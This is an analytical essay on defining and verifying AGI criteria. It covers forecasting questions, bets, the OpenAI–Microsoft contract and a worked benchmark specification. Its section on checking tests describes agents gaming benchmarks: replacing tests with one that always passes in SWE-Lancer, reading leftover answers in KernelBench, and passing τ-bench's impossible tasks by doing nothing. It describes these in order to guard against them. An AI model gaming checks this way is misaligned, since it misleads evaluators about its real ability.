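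The main drawback is cost. Ng gives no budget, but GDPval is a useful comparison. GDPval collected nine comparisons per task for each model, and each took an expert over an hour. Grading one model on 220 tasks therefore took around 2,000 hours, or less if the experts ranked several models together. In Ng's test, someone also has to design the job and supervise it. If that takes a judge 40 hours per job, and a human worker spends 24 hours doing the same job for comparison, fifty jobs would take 3,200 hours. At $50 an hour, that is $160,000 before the cost of running the machine.

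Judges will also disagree. Experts grading the same finished work for GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time. If their verdicts had been a simple yes or no and their errors independent, each would have been right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, at three times the cost. Ng's judges would also set different jobs, so their results would vary more. Comparing the machine with a person on the same job removes some of this variation, since a difficult job is difficult for both, but a judge who knows the weaknesses of language models could still choose a job that exposes them.

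### Does payment keep the test honest?

The best argument for using work as a criterion is that somebody pays for the result. A client who buys a floor plan may build from it, so mistakes cost the client money. The client can also reject the plan for a reason that isn't in any grading rubric, so the system has no fixed scorer to exploit. The next client will want a different building. If such clients keep paying for a system's plans, the system is probably doing the work.

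This argument applies to real sales, and nobody bought the AI's work in any of the three benchmarks. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index only imagine being clients, and at launch they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each decision. One project required GPT-5.5 to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A client who opened the model would see the problem, but an automated judge might miss it. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

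Even real sales don't prove that a system is general. Mazeika and colleagues note that the electronic calculator replaced people who did calculations for a living, but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. MIRI makes a similar point about Google's driverless car, which did a human job using extremely detailed maps. A profit threshold in a contract has the same weakness, because one successful narrow product could meet it. Work is better evidence of generality when the same system does many unrelated jobs, including some its developers didn't prepare it for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably be able to learn new jobs too. That is plausible, but mostly because "without overfitting" already means that the system's skill extends beyond the jobs it trained on.

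Jobs also change when people get new tools. Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it, so human-level ability may be a poor guide to usefulness. Hernández-Orallo observes that people also move into new tasks, such as setting goals for AI systems and monitoring them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were already combining tasks in new ways in AI-related projects.

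This creates a problem for any criterion based on the value of work. Suppose a system can do the work that earns 60% of all wages, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 90% while everything else stays the same. That work now accounts for 6/46, or 13%, of the total, so the system no longer does most economically valuable work, even though it has lost no ability. A criterion can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their prices at a stated date. The Remote Labor Index does something similar when it calculates how much cheaper its original set of projects would be if clients used AI wherever it did acceptable work for less.

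Graders may also be too impressed by work that looks good. On GDPval, GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly, but it finished behind Claude Opus 4.1, whose strength was formatting and layout. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work and its layouts more carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Much of this attention to appearance is legitimate. Before that, over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which no client would want. When experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model had failed to follow instructions, so they were not judging on looks alone. Polish is a bigger problem when it hides mistakes that take months to appear, such as a wrong formula in a budget. Paying clients can miss those too, so repeat business is better evidence of good work than a first payment.

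Waiting for sales, however, would make the criterion slow. Patwardhan and colleagues note that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread because laws, habits and procedures had to change. A machine might be able to do most jobs long before employers let it. Nilsson's relaxed version of the employment test avoids this delay by counting only what machines could do, but then no real customer judges the work. Sun and colleagues explain AI's modest economic effect differently. They say the usual benchmarks measure real work poorly and so make systems look more useful than they are. Both explanations could be true. Selling a system's work to a sample of clients in many occupations would help distinguish them, since people with money at stake would judge the work without waiting for whole industries to change.

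### Physical work

Nilsson's housekeeping cleaner and Wozniak's coffee-making robot have to do physical work, but Ng's remote worker doesn't, and all three benchmarks leave out physical tasks. GDPval includes an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, then tests only the digital ones, so a machine could do all the digital tasks perfectly and still be unable to do the whole job. OpenAI's criterion doesn't specify whether physical work counts.

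If physical work counts, a system may fail because its robot has clumsy fingers or a weak battery, which has little to do with general intelligence. A surgeon who becomes paralysed, for example, still knows how to operate. If physical work doesn't count, passing is evidence only that the machine can do remote work, not that it can do nursing or plumbing. The criterion should therefore name the tasks the machine must do in each occupation, not just the occupation.

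Organisers could also test a machine's knowledge of physical work without a robot, by having an unskilled person follow its spoken instructions. Guiding someone through a boiler repair would take a good deal of knowledge about boilers, although the person's common sense would fill some of the gaps in the instructions.

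## Wording and judging a criterion: forecasts, bets, contracts and public claims

Once a criterion names its tasks, someone still has to decide whether a machine has done them. Forecasting questions, bets and contracts need rules for this, because the losing side has a reason to dispute the verdict. The rules should state who decides, on what evidence and by what date, and what happens if the test stops existing.

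A test named in a criterion can stop being held. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and administrators later declare the outcomes. Its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years after the last Loebner contest and was resolved as "Ambiguous". Another Metaculus question requires a Turing test "of the type that would win" the silver medal. That wording can still apply after the contest has ended, but someone has to decide whether a new test is of the right type.

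### Four conditions for "weakly general AI"

The second wording comes from the best-known forecasting question about general AI, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which a user called Anthony posted in January 2020. The original text requires a single system to meet four conditions and describes them all as easy for a typical college-educated person. But one condition is to reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, an American college admission exam, and by definition only about a quarter of students do.

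| Condition | Relevant result | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of five-minute games | Contest defunct, equivalent test disputed |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | UNICORN scored 91.3% in 2021 | Met by a specially trained system |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 in 2023, and 600 was enough in 2016 | Score reached, training limit hard to verify |
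| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | The best program without built-in knowledge of the game had 43,791 points in February 2023 | Reported as unmet in February 2026 |

The Loebner condition is probably the hardest to judge. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reports that the 2018 final had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four 25-minute rounds, each judge questioned a program and a person. A program needed to fool half the judges. According to the post, this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one where people look for the system's weak points.

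Four judges are too few for a reliable verdict. If a machine seems so human that each judge can only guess, it has an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four, so it would miss the medal nearly a third of the time. A machine that fools each judge only 30% of the time would still win the medal 35% of the time. The word "reliably" in the condition should rule out lucky wins, but the question doesn't state how many tests a system must pass.

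Metaculus's administrators have read the condition as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because Loebner judges had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas. On that reading, the five-minute games with students and paid volunteers don't qualify. The Finnish experiment, whose games lasted at least 30 minutes, comes closer, but its judges asked a median of only five questions each.

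The SAT condition has the opposite problem. Any exam board could mark the answers, but hardly anyone can check the limit on training data. Developers rarely disclose what data they train their models on, and old SAT papers are widely available online. The limit sensibly guarded against memorised answers, but a company may not know whether its own model complies.

The Atari condition also limits how the system learns. The 100 hours of play it allows amount to 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, while researchers customarily trained Atari programs on 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) is the source of the table's 43,791-point figure, but a score doesn't show how many rooms a program found or how long it practised. A language model may also have read complete guides to the game, and it is unclear whether that knowledge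 would disqualify it under the condition's requirement to learn from "just visual inputs".

### What "a single system" adds

According to Blockchain News, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had already met several of the conditions and that only the Atari game remained. This is a fair tally of what AI systems can do between them, but the question requires one system to meet all the conditions. UNICORN, for example, couldn't read an image of an exam page.

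The rule is meant to exclude a combination of four specialised programs. A qualifying system must be integrated enough to, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. A developer could still train one language model further on schemas, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Such a model would be a single system and could talk about all three tasks, but its success would be little evidence that it could do a fifth task.

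Old benchmarks are also a problem under this rule, because developers have little reason to run their latest model on WinoGrande or an Atari game from the 1980s. A system might be able to meet every condition for years before anyone demonstrates it.

The question can resolve without a demonstration if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges accept it much later.

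That dating rule may explain why forecasters gave substantial probability to dates that had already passed. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, meaning a one-in-four chance that the milestone would be dated 23 September 2026 or earlier. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts, but others could reasonably think that a system already announced would turn out to qualify.

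The Decoder once reported a median forecast of January 2026 for this question, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. That January passed without a resolution, but this is only weak evidence against the forecasters, because a median date implies an even chance that the event comes later.

### Barnett's two replacements

Matthew Barnett, another Metaculus user, wrote a harder question about the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves its rules as they stood in February 2026. Where the older question asks for things a typical graduate can do easily, this one asks for things that at least some humans can do:

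- pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, once someone has given the system a suitable robot body;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects;
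- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

This is the only one of Metaculus's main AGI criteria that tests physical skill, which it does through the model car condition. The last two conditions use fixed public datasets, so they are easy to check but open to contamination. According to a copy of the rules on the prediction-market site Manifold, a committee of the author and two experts can also resolve the question without waiting for a demonstration or a claim from developers.

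Barnett later called his definition out of date and wrote another question that uses only conversation. This question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), opened in July 2022.

| | First general AI system | Long, informed, adversarial Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Conversation, assembly, academic questions and programming | Conversation |
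| Conversation length | Two hours | At least two hours |
| Judges | People told to ask difficult questions | Experts on AI and how it fails |
| Human competitors | No special expertise required | Experts on AI who try to prove they are human |
| Pass mark for the conversation | Not stated | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least a fifth of the people |
| Final say on the Turing test | Metaculus's administrators | Metaculus's administrators |
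| Median in October 2025 | June 2033 | 10 May 2029 |

The second question has much stricter conditions than the first but a lenient pass mark. Suppose a judge compares the AI with five people and picks the one most likely to be the machine. A judge who guessed would be right one time in six. Under Barnett's rule, the AI passes even if half the judges identify it, which is three times the chance rate. Such a machine would be clearly distinguishable from people over many tests, although expert judges would be unsure in any one test.

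Forecasters expected AI to pass the conversation-only test about four years sooner, which makes sense because the other question requires three achievements in addition to a Turing test. By October 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, more than two and a half years earlier than the median a year before.

Some people doubt that even this question is strict enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market with only a handful of traders, stood at 76% in April 2026. It will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which is far harder to check than the Metaculus criterion.

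### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

The oldest of the major bets concerns a Turing test that the bettors designed themselves. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that "no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test" by 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against him. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does, according to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002).

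The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) lays down its rules. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed interview with the computer and with three human competitors, making 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to do two things:

1. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. When the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem, its median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

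The second requirement stops a machine from winning just because the judges call everyone human. A committee oversees the test, with one member for each bettor and a third whom both sides accept.

A pass in some other Turing test therefore doesn't win the bet, even if it is widely reported. Kurzweil had a financial interest in agreeing when the organisers of the 2014 contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that he instead posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The San Diego experiment doesn't settle the bet either, because its games lasted only five or fifteen minutes.

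The bet was still open in October 2025, when the Metaculus version of the question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which counts only an announcement by the foundation, has shown 60%. The two figures may date from different times, so the gap doesn't prove that forecasters on the two sites disagree.

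One risk is that no company will enter a suitable machine. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a trader argued that nobody would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. That risk is smaller than it sounds, because in San Diego written instructions were enough to make a model pose as a person without extra training, though keeping up a false identity for two hours is harder. The trader also pointed out that either man could concede. Kapor might decide that AI was clever enough even if it had never pretended to be human, which would settle the bet without showing whether a machine could pass the test.

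### Marcus, Musk and Brundage

A bet also needs someone to take the other side. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a wager on AGI by 2029, with a list of five tasks. Musk didn't reply, though Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other people's contributions raised the pool to $500,000 and that Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the wager alongside the Kapor–Kurzweil bet.

Marcus found an opponent at the end of 2024 in Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, where he advised on preparing for AGI. Their list has ten tasks, and they set the end of 2027 as the deadline:

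1. Watch a new film, follow its plot twists and answer questions about the characters' motives.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
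7. Write books of Pulitzer Prize standard with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar standard, also with little or no help.
9. Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries, again with little or no help.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges decides. Brundage is staking ten dollars for each one Marcus stakes, so he would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even.

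The pass mark allows two failures, so a winning set must include at least one of the three prize-standard achievements. Hardly any human could manage one of those, and they are also the hardest to judge. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery holds up, but this panel will have to decide soon after 2027. "Bug-free" is also difficult to judge, because failing to find bugs in 10,000 lines of code doesn't prove that none exist. The tenth task is much easier to check because a computer can verify each converted proof, though someone must still choose which proofs to try and confirm that the formal statement matches the original.

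The bet is undecided, and its deadline hasn't passed. In September 2026, Marcus cited the bet's list in reply to a claim that AGI had arrived. He had published the list well before anyone could know how the models of 2026 would perform, so critics can't fairly accuse him of moving the goalposts.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

The most consequential AGI criterion was in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. When Microsoft invested, the companies agreed that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI and that OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI's public definition of AGI was too vague to settle a dispute between them, because it did not define "most economically valuable work".

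In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial threshold for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Someone would still have to judge whether a system had that capability, because accountants can only measure profits already made.

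A new agreement in October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Several rights depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
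- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided.

OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so it made sense to have an independent panel decide. But the companies' announcement named neither the experts on the panel nor the test they would apply, and a panel's verdict is hard to predict when it hasn't been given a definition of AGI.

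OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how OpenAI's technology progresses, so a declaration of AGI would no longer stop them. The companies replaced the milestone with a date, which is far easier to check.

### The claims of September 2026

Five months later, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was more cautious about the date, saying people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said flatly that "AGI has arrived." Neither man named a definition, a test or a pass mark.

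Brockman's statement could not resolve the Metaculus question about weakly general AI. Under the question's rules, a developer's statement counts only if it claims that a system meets the four conditions, and Brockman did not mention Winograd schemas or Atari games.

On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests researchers had proposed. It first listed the available scores, including those on ARC-AGI-3 and Agents' Last Exam, and OpenAI's figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A table then showed what each test evaluates and what Astra had achieved.

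The table begins with two tests that nobody had reported running on Astra:

| Test | What it evaluates | Entry for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Conversation equivalent to a human's | Prior GPT evidence |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something that the system's designers can't account for through its design | Prior GPT evidence |

"Prior GPT evidence" means that the results came from earlier models. This is a gap in the case for Astra because, as the AGI Society points out elsewhere, abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. The AGI Society was discussing OpenAI's newly announced proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an unreleased, more capable model produced the proof and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The same caution applies to the first row of the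 AGI Society's own table, because a newer model is usually better at mathematics but not necessarily better at seeming human.

The comparison also covers the Marcus–Brundage list, the coffee test, the employment test and separate benchmarks for robots, self-driving cars and automated science. Astra had no direct test results for some of the proposed abilities. The report is useful mainly because it shows how much of the claim remained untested. It doesn't refute Huang or Brockman, because neither named a standard for judging the claim.

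A claim of AGI is easier to assess if it names a standard. Google DeepMind's levels placed the language models of 2023 at "Emerging AGI", the first level, and no model had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to the usual meaning of AGI. Anyone who relies on the levels therefore has to say which one Astra has reached. ARC Prize, which has its own definition, declined to call Astra AGI despite Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there would probably never be a single test. That is a good reason not to rely on one benchmark, but it doesn't justify claiming AGI without any, because a criterion can combine many tests.

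### Who writes the definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) treats such disputes as a governance problem. Its example is the 2023 argument over whether GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. People largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether that counted. More test results would not have settled the argument, because the two sides were applying different standards.

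The paper proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI (Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI). It assesses how well an existing definition could settle a public dispute, but doesn't supply a new definition. The first part rates the definition on five ordinal criteria, which put definitions in order without measuring the distance between them. These ratings are meant to reveal hidden choices. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much time and help each side gets. The second part audits who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise the standard.

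The paper demonstrated the procedure on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra.

| How the definition measures AGI | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can be certified |
| Levels of capability | Not certified |
| Psychological profile of abilities | Not certified |
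| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not certified |
| Replacing human labour | Undetermined without evidence about jobs |
| Rejecting AGI as a yes-or-no category | No verdict |

So the same claim about the same systems can be right, wrong or undecided, depending on the definition. The paper concludes that public bodies should be able to contest and revise the definitions companies give them, a capacity it calls definitional sovereignty.

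The audit is the more original part, and it also works for contracts and bets, which the paper does not rate. The results of applying it to the cases above follow.

| Criterion | Who wrote it | Who certifies a pass | Who gains from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI question | A Metaculus user | The developers, or the author and two experts in a dispute | The developers |
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Both bettors | Three judges, under a joint committee | Kurzweil's foundation |
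| Marcus–Brundage bet | Both bettors | A panel of judges | Brundage's chosen charity |
| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement of October 2025 | Both companies | An independent panel | OpenAI |
| Claims of September 2026 | Nobody | The speakers | OpenAI and Nvidia |

Bets do well here because people with opposite interests had to agree on the wording before either knew the result. The two executives' claims do worst because Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI and OpenAI sells the model. The claims may still be true, but these financial interests are a reason to have someone else check them.

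DAF-AGI has not yet had such a check. Its one author chose the definitions, sorted them into groups, scored them and ran the demonstration. The paper acknowledges this and calls for others to apply the framework independently. If two trained raters scored the same definition very differently, the framework would have reproduced the kind of disagreement it was designed to resolve.

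## A worked specification for a proto-general criterion

A proto-general system could be described as a single system that can learn and do most remote tasks that a competent adult can learn in a day. This is a lower bar than the general capability of a competent human, because it leaves out physical work and anything that takes longer than a day to learn. The description is too loose to check, since people could disagree about what "most", "remote", "competent" and "learn" mean, so the criterion in the table replaces those words with rules. The criterion is an illustration. Nobody has applied it to a system, and another designer could reasonably choose different numbers.

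| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Organisers draw 400 job duties at random, 50 from each of eight domains, and write a task for each after the developer freezes the system |
| Conditions | Eight hours to learn, four hours to do the work, one attempt, and at most $300 per task |
| Harness | The one that customers get, with the same settings for every task |
| Scoring | A piece of work passes if at least two of three graders would accept it |
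| Pass mark | 336 of the 400 tasks, and 37 of the 50 in every domain |
| Human baseline | Two adults per task who are new to the work and have the same time and training material |
| Judge | Graders from the occupation who don't know who did the work, under an organiser with no stake in the result |
| Date | The criterion expires three years after publication |

### Tasks that no system has seen

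The tasks should represent remote work as a whole, not just the tasks that are easy to collect. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily available data, and only 17.1% drew any at random. The organisers start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, which Patwardhan and colleagues also used. They remove duties that require physical presence, a licence or more than a day's training. They sort the rest into eight domains, such as writing, record-keeping, research, customer service, scheduling, layout, audio and video, and operating unfamiliar software.

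Every exclusion narrows the claim, so the organisers publish a list of what they removed. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work. They ruled out 21, including search-engine optimisation, whose results take too long to appear, and ended up with projects from 23. A score on those projects is weak evidence about the other 41 categories.

Writers then turn each duty into a task that includes something new to learn. For the duty of taking bookings, a writer might invent a ferry company with a twelve-page rule book, a booking program and several difficult customers. The system can't have memorised the rules, because the writer invented them after its training ended. To check that the tasks require learning, the organisers also run the system on a sample of them without the new material. If it does almost as well, it was mostly using what it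 already knew.

### One system and one attempt

Before the writers start, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model and its harness. After that, nobody may change the prompt, tools or settings to suit a particular task. Otherwise, a developer could enter eight specialised programs under one name. The criterion tests the whole product, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, but allows only software that customers also get.

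The organisers clear the system's memory between tasks so that nothing left over from one can help with another. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends this precaution and cites KernelBench, a programming benchmark that left the correct answers in the computer's memory, where an AI agent could read them.

Graders see one piece of work per task. If they saw four and counted the best, a system with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 97% of the time. The system may still write several drafts and choose among them itself, within the limits. The $300 limit equals twelve hours of a person's time at $25 an hour. Without it, a developer could spend thousands of dollars on computing to do a job worth $300.

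### Which people to compare with

Researchers have chosen very different people for their human baselines. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, while Patwardhan and colleagues used experienced professionals. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience related to their tasks and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparation. At least two attempted each task, and the best result became the baseline. This sets a higher standard than an average expert's result would. If two experts each have an independent 60% chance of succeeding, at least one succeeds 84% of the time.

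The claim concerns what a competent adult can learn in a day, so experts would be the wrong comparison. The organisers recruit from the population that Burnell and colleagues describe and exclude anyone who has already done the job. Participants earn $25 an hour, plus a bonus for work that the graders accept, to motivate them. They use the same software as the AI system but no AI assistants. The organisers publish the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires.

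One group of people decides which tasks to keep, and another provides the baseline. Three people try each candidate task, and it stays if at least two succeed. This rule gives "can learn in a day" a definite meaning, but it lets some tasks in by luck. A task that only 40% of people can learn has a 35% chance of staying, and if it stays, its screening results will show a success rate of at least 67%. Two new people therefore attempt each remaining task, and only their results count towards the baseline. If they succeed less than 80% of the time, the round is void, because either the tasks are too hard for the claim or the graders are too strict.

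### Blind grading

Three people who do the job for a living decide whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this kind of overall verdict after finding that work could meet every item on a detailed checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

It is hard to hide from graders who did the work. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person, so the graders may have recognised them. The organisers can convert all the work to the same file formats and ask the graders afterwards to guess which pieces came from a machine. If the guesses are much better than chance, the organisers should publish the guessing results next to the score, because the graders may have been biased for or against machines.

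AI graders would be cheaper, but the illustration relies on people because it is uncertain how well AI graders match human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues built an AI grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, found that three AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons. One of them agreed with human experts on 23 of 32, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 55% to 84%, so that judge may agree with experts only slightly more often than chance.

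### The pass rule

The illustration sets the threshold for "most" at 80%. Strictly, the word means more than half, but few employers would say that someone who fails 45% of assignments can do the job. The threshold applies to the system's success rate on all tasks of this kind, which a sample can only estimate, so the whole 95% interval around the score must lie above 80%.

The usual formula for such intervals is unreliable with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. If a system gets every item right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if no doubt remained. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

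[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks passed, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also supports using Wilson intervals. With only 15 items, they contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data.

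| Tasks passed | Score | 95% interval | Clears a bar of 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 76.7% to 90.7% | No |
| 88 of 100 | 88% | 80.2% to 93.0% | Yes |
| 336 of 400 | 84% | 80.1% to 87.3% | Yes |
| 340 of 400 | 85% | 81.2% to 88.2% | Yes |

The same score of 85% fails with 100 tasks and passes with 400. There is also a shortcut for finding the pass mark. The lower end of the interval is above a bar b whenever

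p > b + 1.96√(b(1 − b)/n)

For a bar of 80% and 400 tasks, the observed pass rate p must be greater than 83.9%, which means at least 336 passes. A system whose true rate is exactly 80% would reach that mark about once in forty rounds. One whose true rate is 85% would reach it about 74% of the time, but would reach the equivalent mark for 100 tasks only 25% of the time. A small test would therefore fail most systems whose true rate is only slightly above the bar.

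The mark may need to be higher if several systems enter the same round or if results on different tasks are correlated. If ten systems with a true rate of 80% enter, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 22%. Requiring 343 passes brings it back to about 2.5%. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but a system that misreads one writer's instructions may fail all of that writer's tasks. Suppose each writer produces four tasks, and results on tasks by the same writer have a correlation of 0.1. The 400 tasks then carry as much information as 308 independent ones, and the mark rises to 338. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to 342, so a system with 340 passes fails. The organisers have to estimate the correlation in a pilot and fix the mark before the round.

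Without a minimum for each domain, a system could reach 340 by passing 340 of the 350 tasks in seven domains and none in the eighth. The illustration therefore requires a success rate above 60% in every domain, which by the same shortcut means 37 passes out of 50. A system with a true success rate of 85% in every domain would meet all eight minimums about 90% of the time.

### Checking the test itself

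Many well-known benchmarks fail basic checks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, from defining what the benchmark measures to announcing when it is no longer maintained. For 14 of them, the makers neither ran the same model more than once nor reported the uncertainty of their results. For 17, they provided no easy way to reproduce the original scores. MMLU, one of the most widely used, came last with 5.5 points out of 15.

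Zhu and colleagues wrote a similar checklist for benchmarks that give AI agents multi-step tasks. It covers whether a system can succeed only if it has the ability in question, whether a passing grade means the system did the task, and how the benchmark's makers report their results. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven failed on the first point, seven on the second and all ten on the third. The makers of eight did not acknowledge the weaknesses.

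Some of the faults were large. In τ-bench, which tests customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The grader checks that the agent has left the booking alone, so a program that did nothing passed all of these tasks and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100%.

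A designer can guard against such faults with little effort. Before each round of the illustrative test, the organisers run one program that returns nothing and another that copies out all the training material. If either passes more than four of the 400 tasks, they fix the grading before starting the round. The ferry company's booking program and similar software run on the organisers' own computers, because live websites change. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 points.

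Later work has applied and extended the checklists. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) checks its own benchmark against the list by Zhu and colleagues and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to report their plan before they use the test, for judges to be trained, and for checks on whether a model can recognise that it is being tested. But a checklist sets only a minimum standard. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could raise its score by concentrating on the easy items, and that their scores don't establish construct validity. So even a perfect score would not show that the eight domains are the right ones.

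### Adverse results, leaks and expiry

The organisers publish in advance the results that would count against the criterion:

- GPT-4, with the software available in 2023, passes. Few people would call that system general even in this limited sense, so its success would mean that the test is too easy.
- A system passes but completes fewer than 30 of 50 tasks in a ninth domain, which the organisers choose beforehand and keep secret until the round ends. Its success would then probably not extend beyond the eight domains that developers could prepare for.

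The ninth domain is a fairly sensitive check, because a system that could do only half of such tasks would score below 30 about nine times in ten. Developers will know the domain after each round, so the next round needs a new one.

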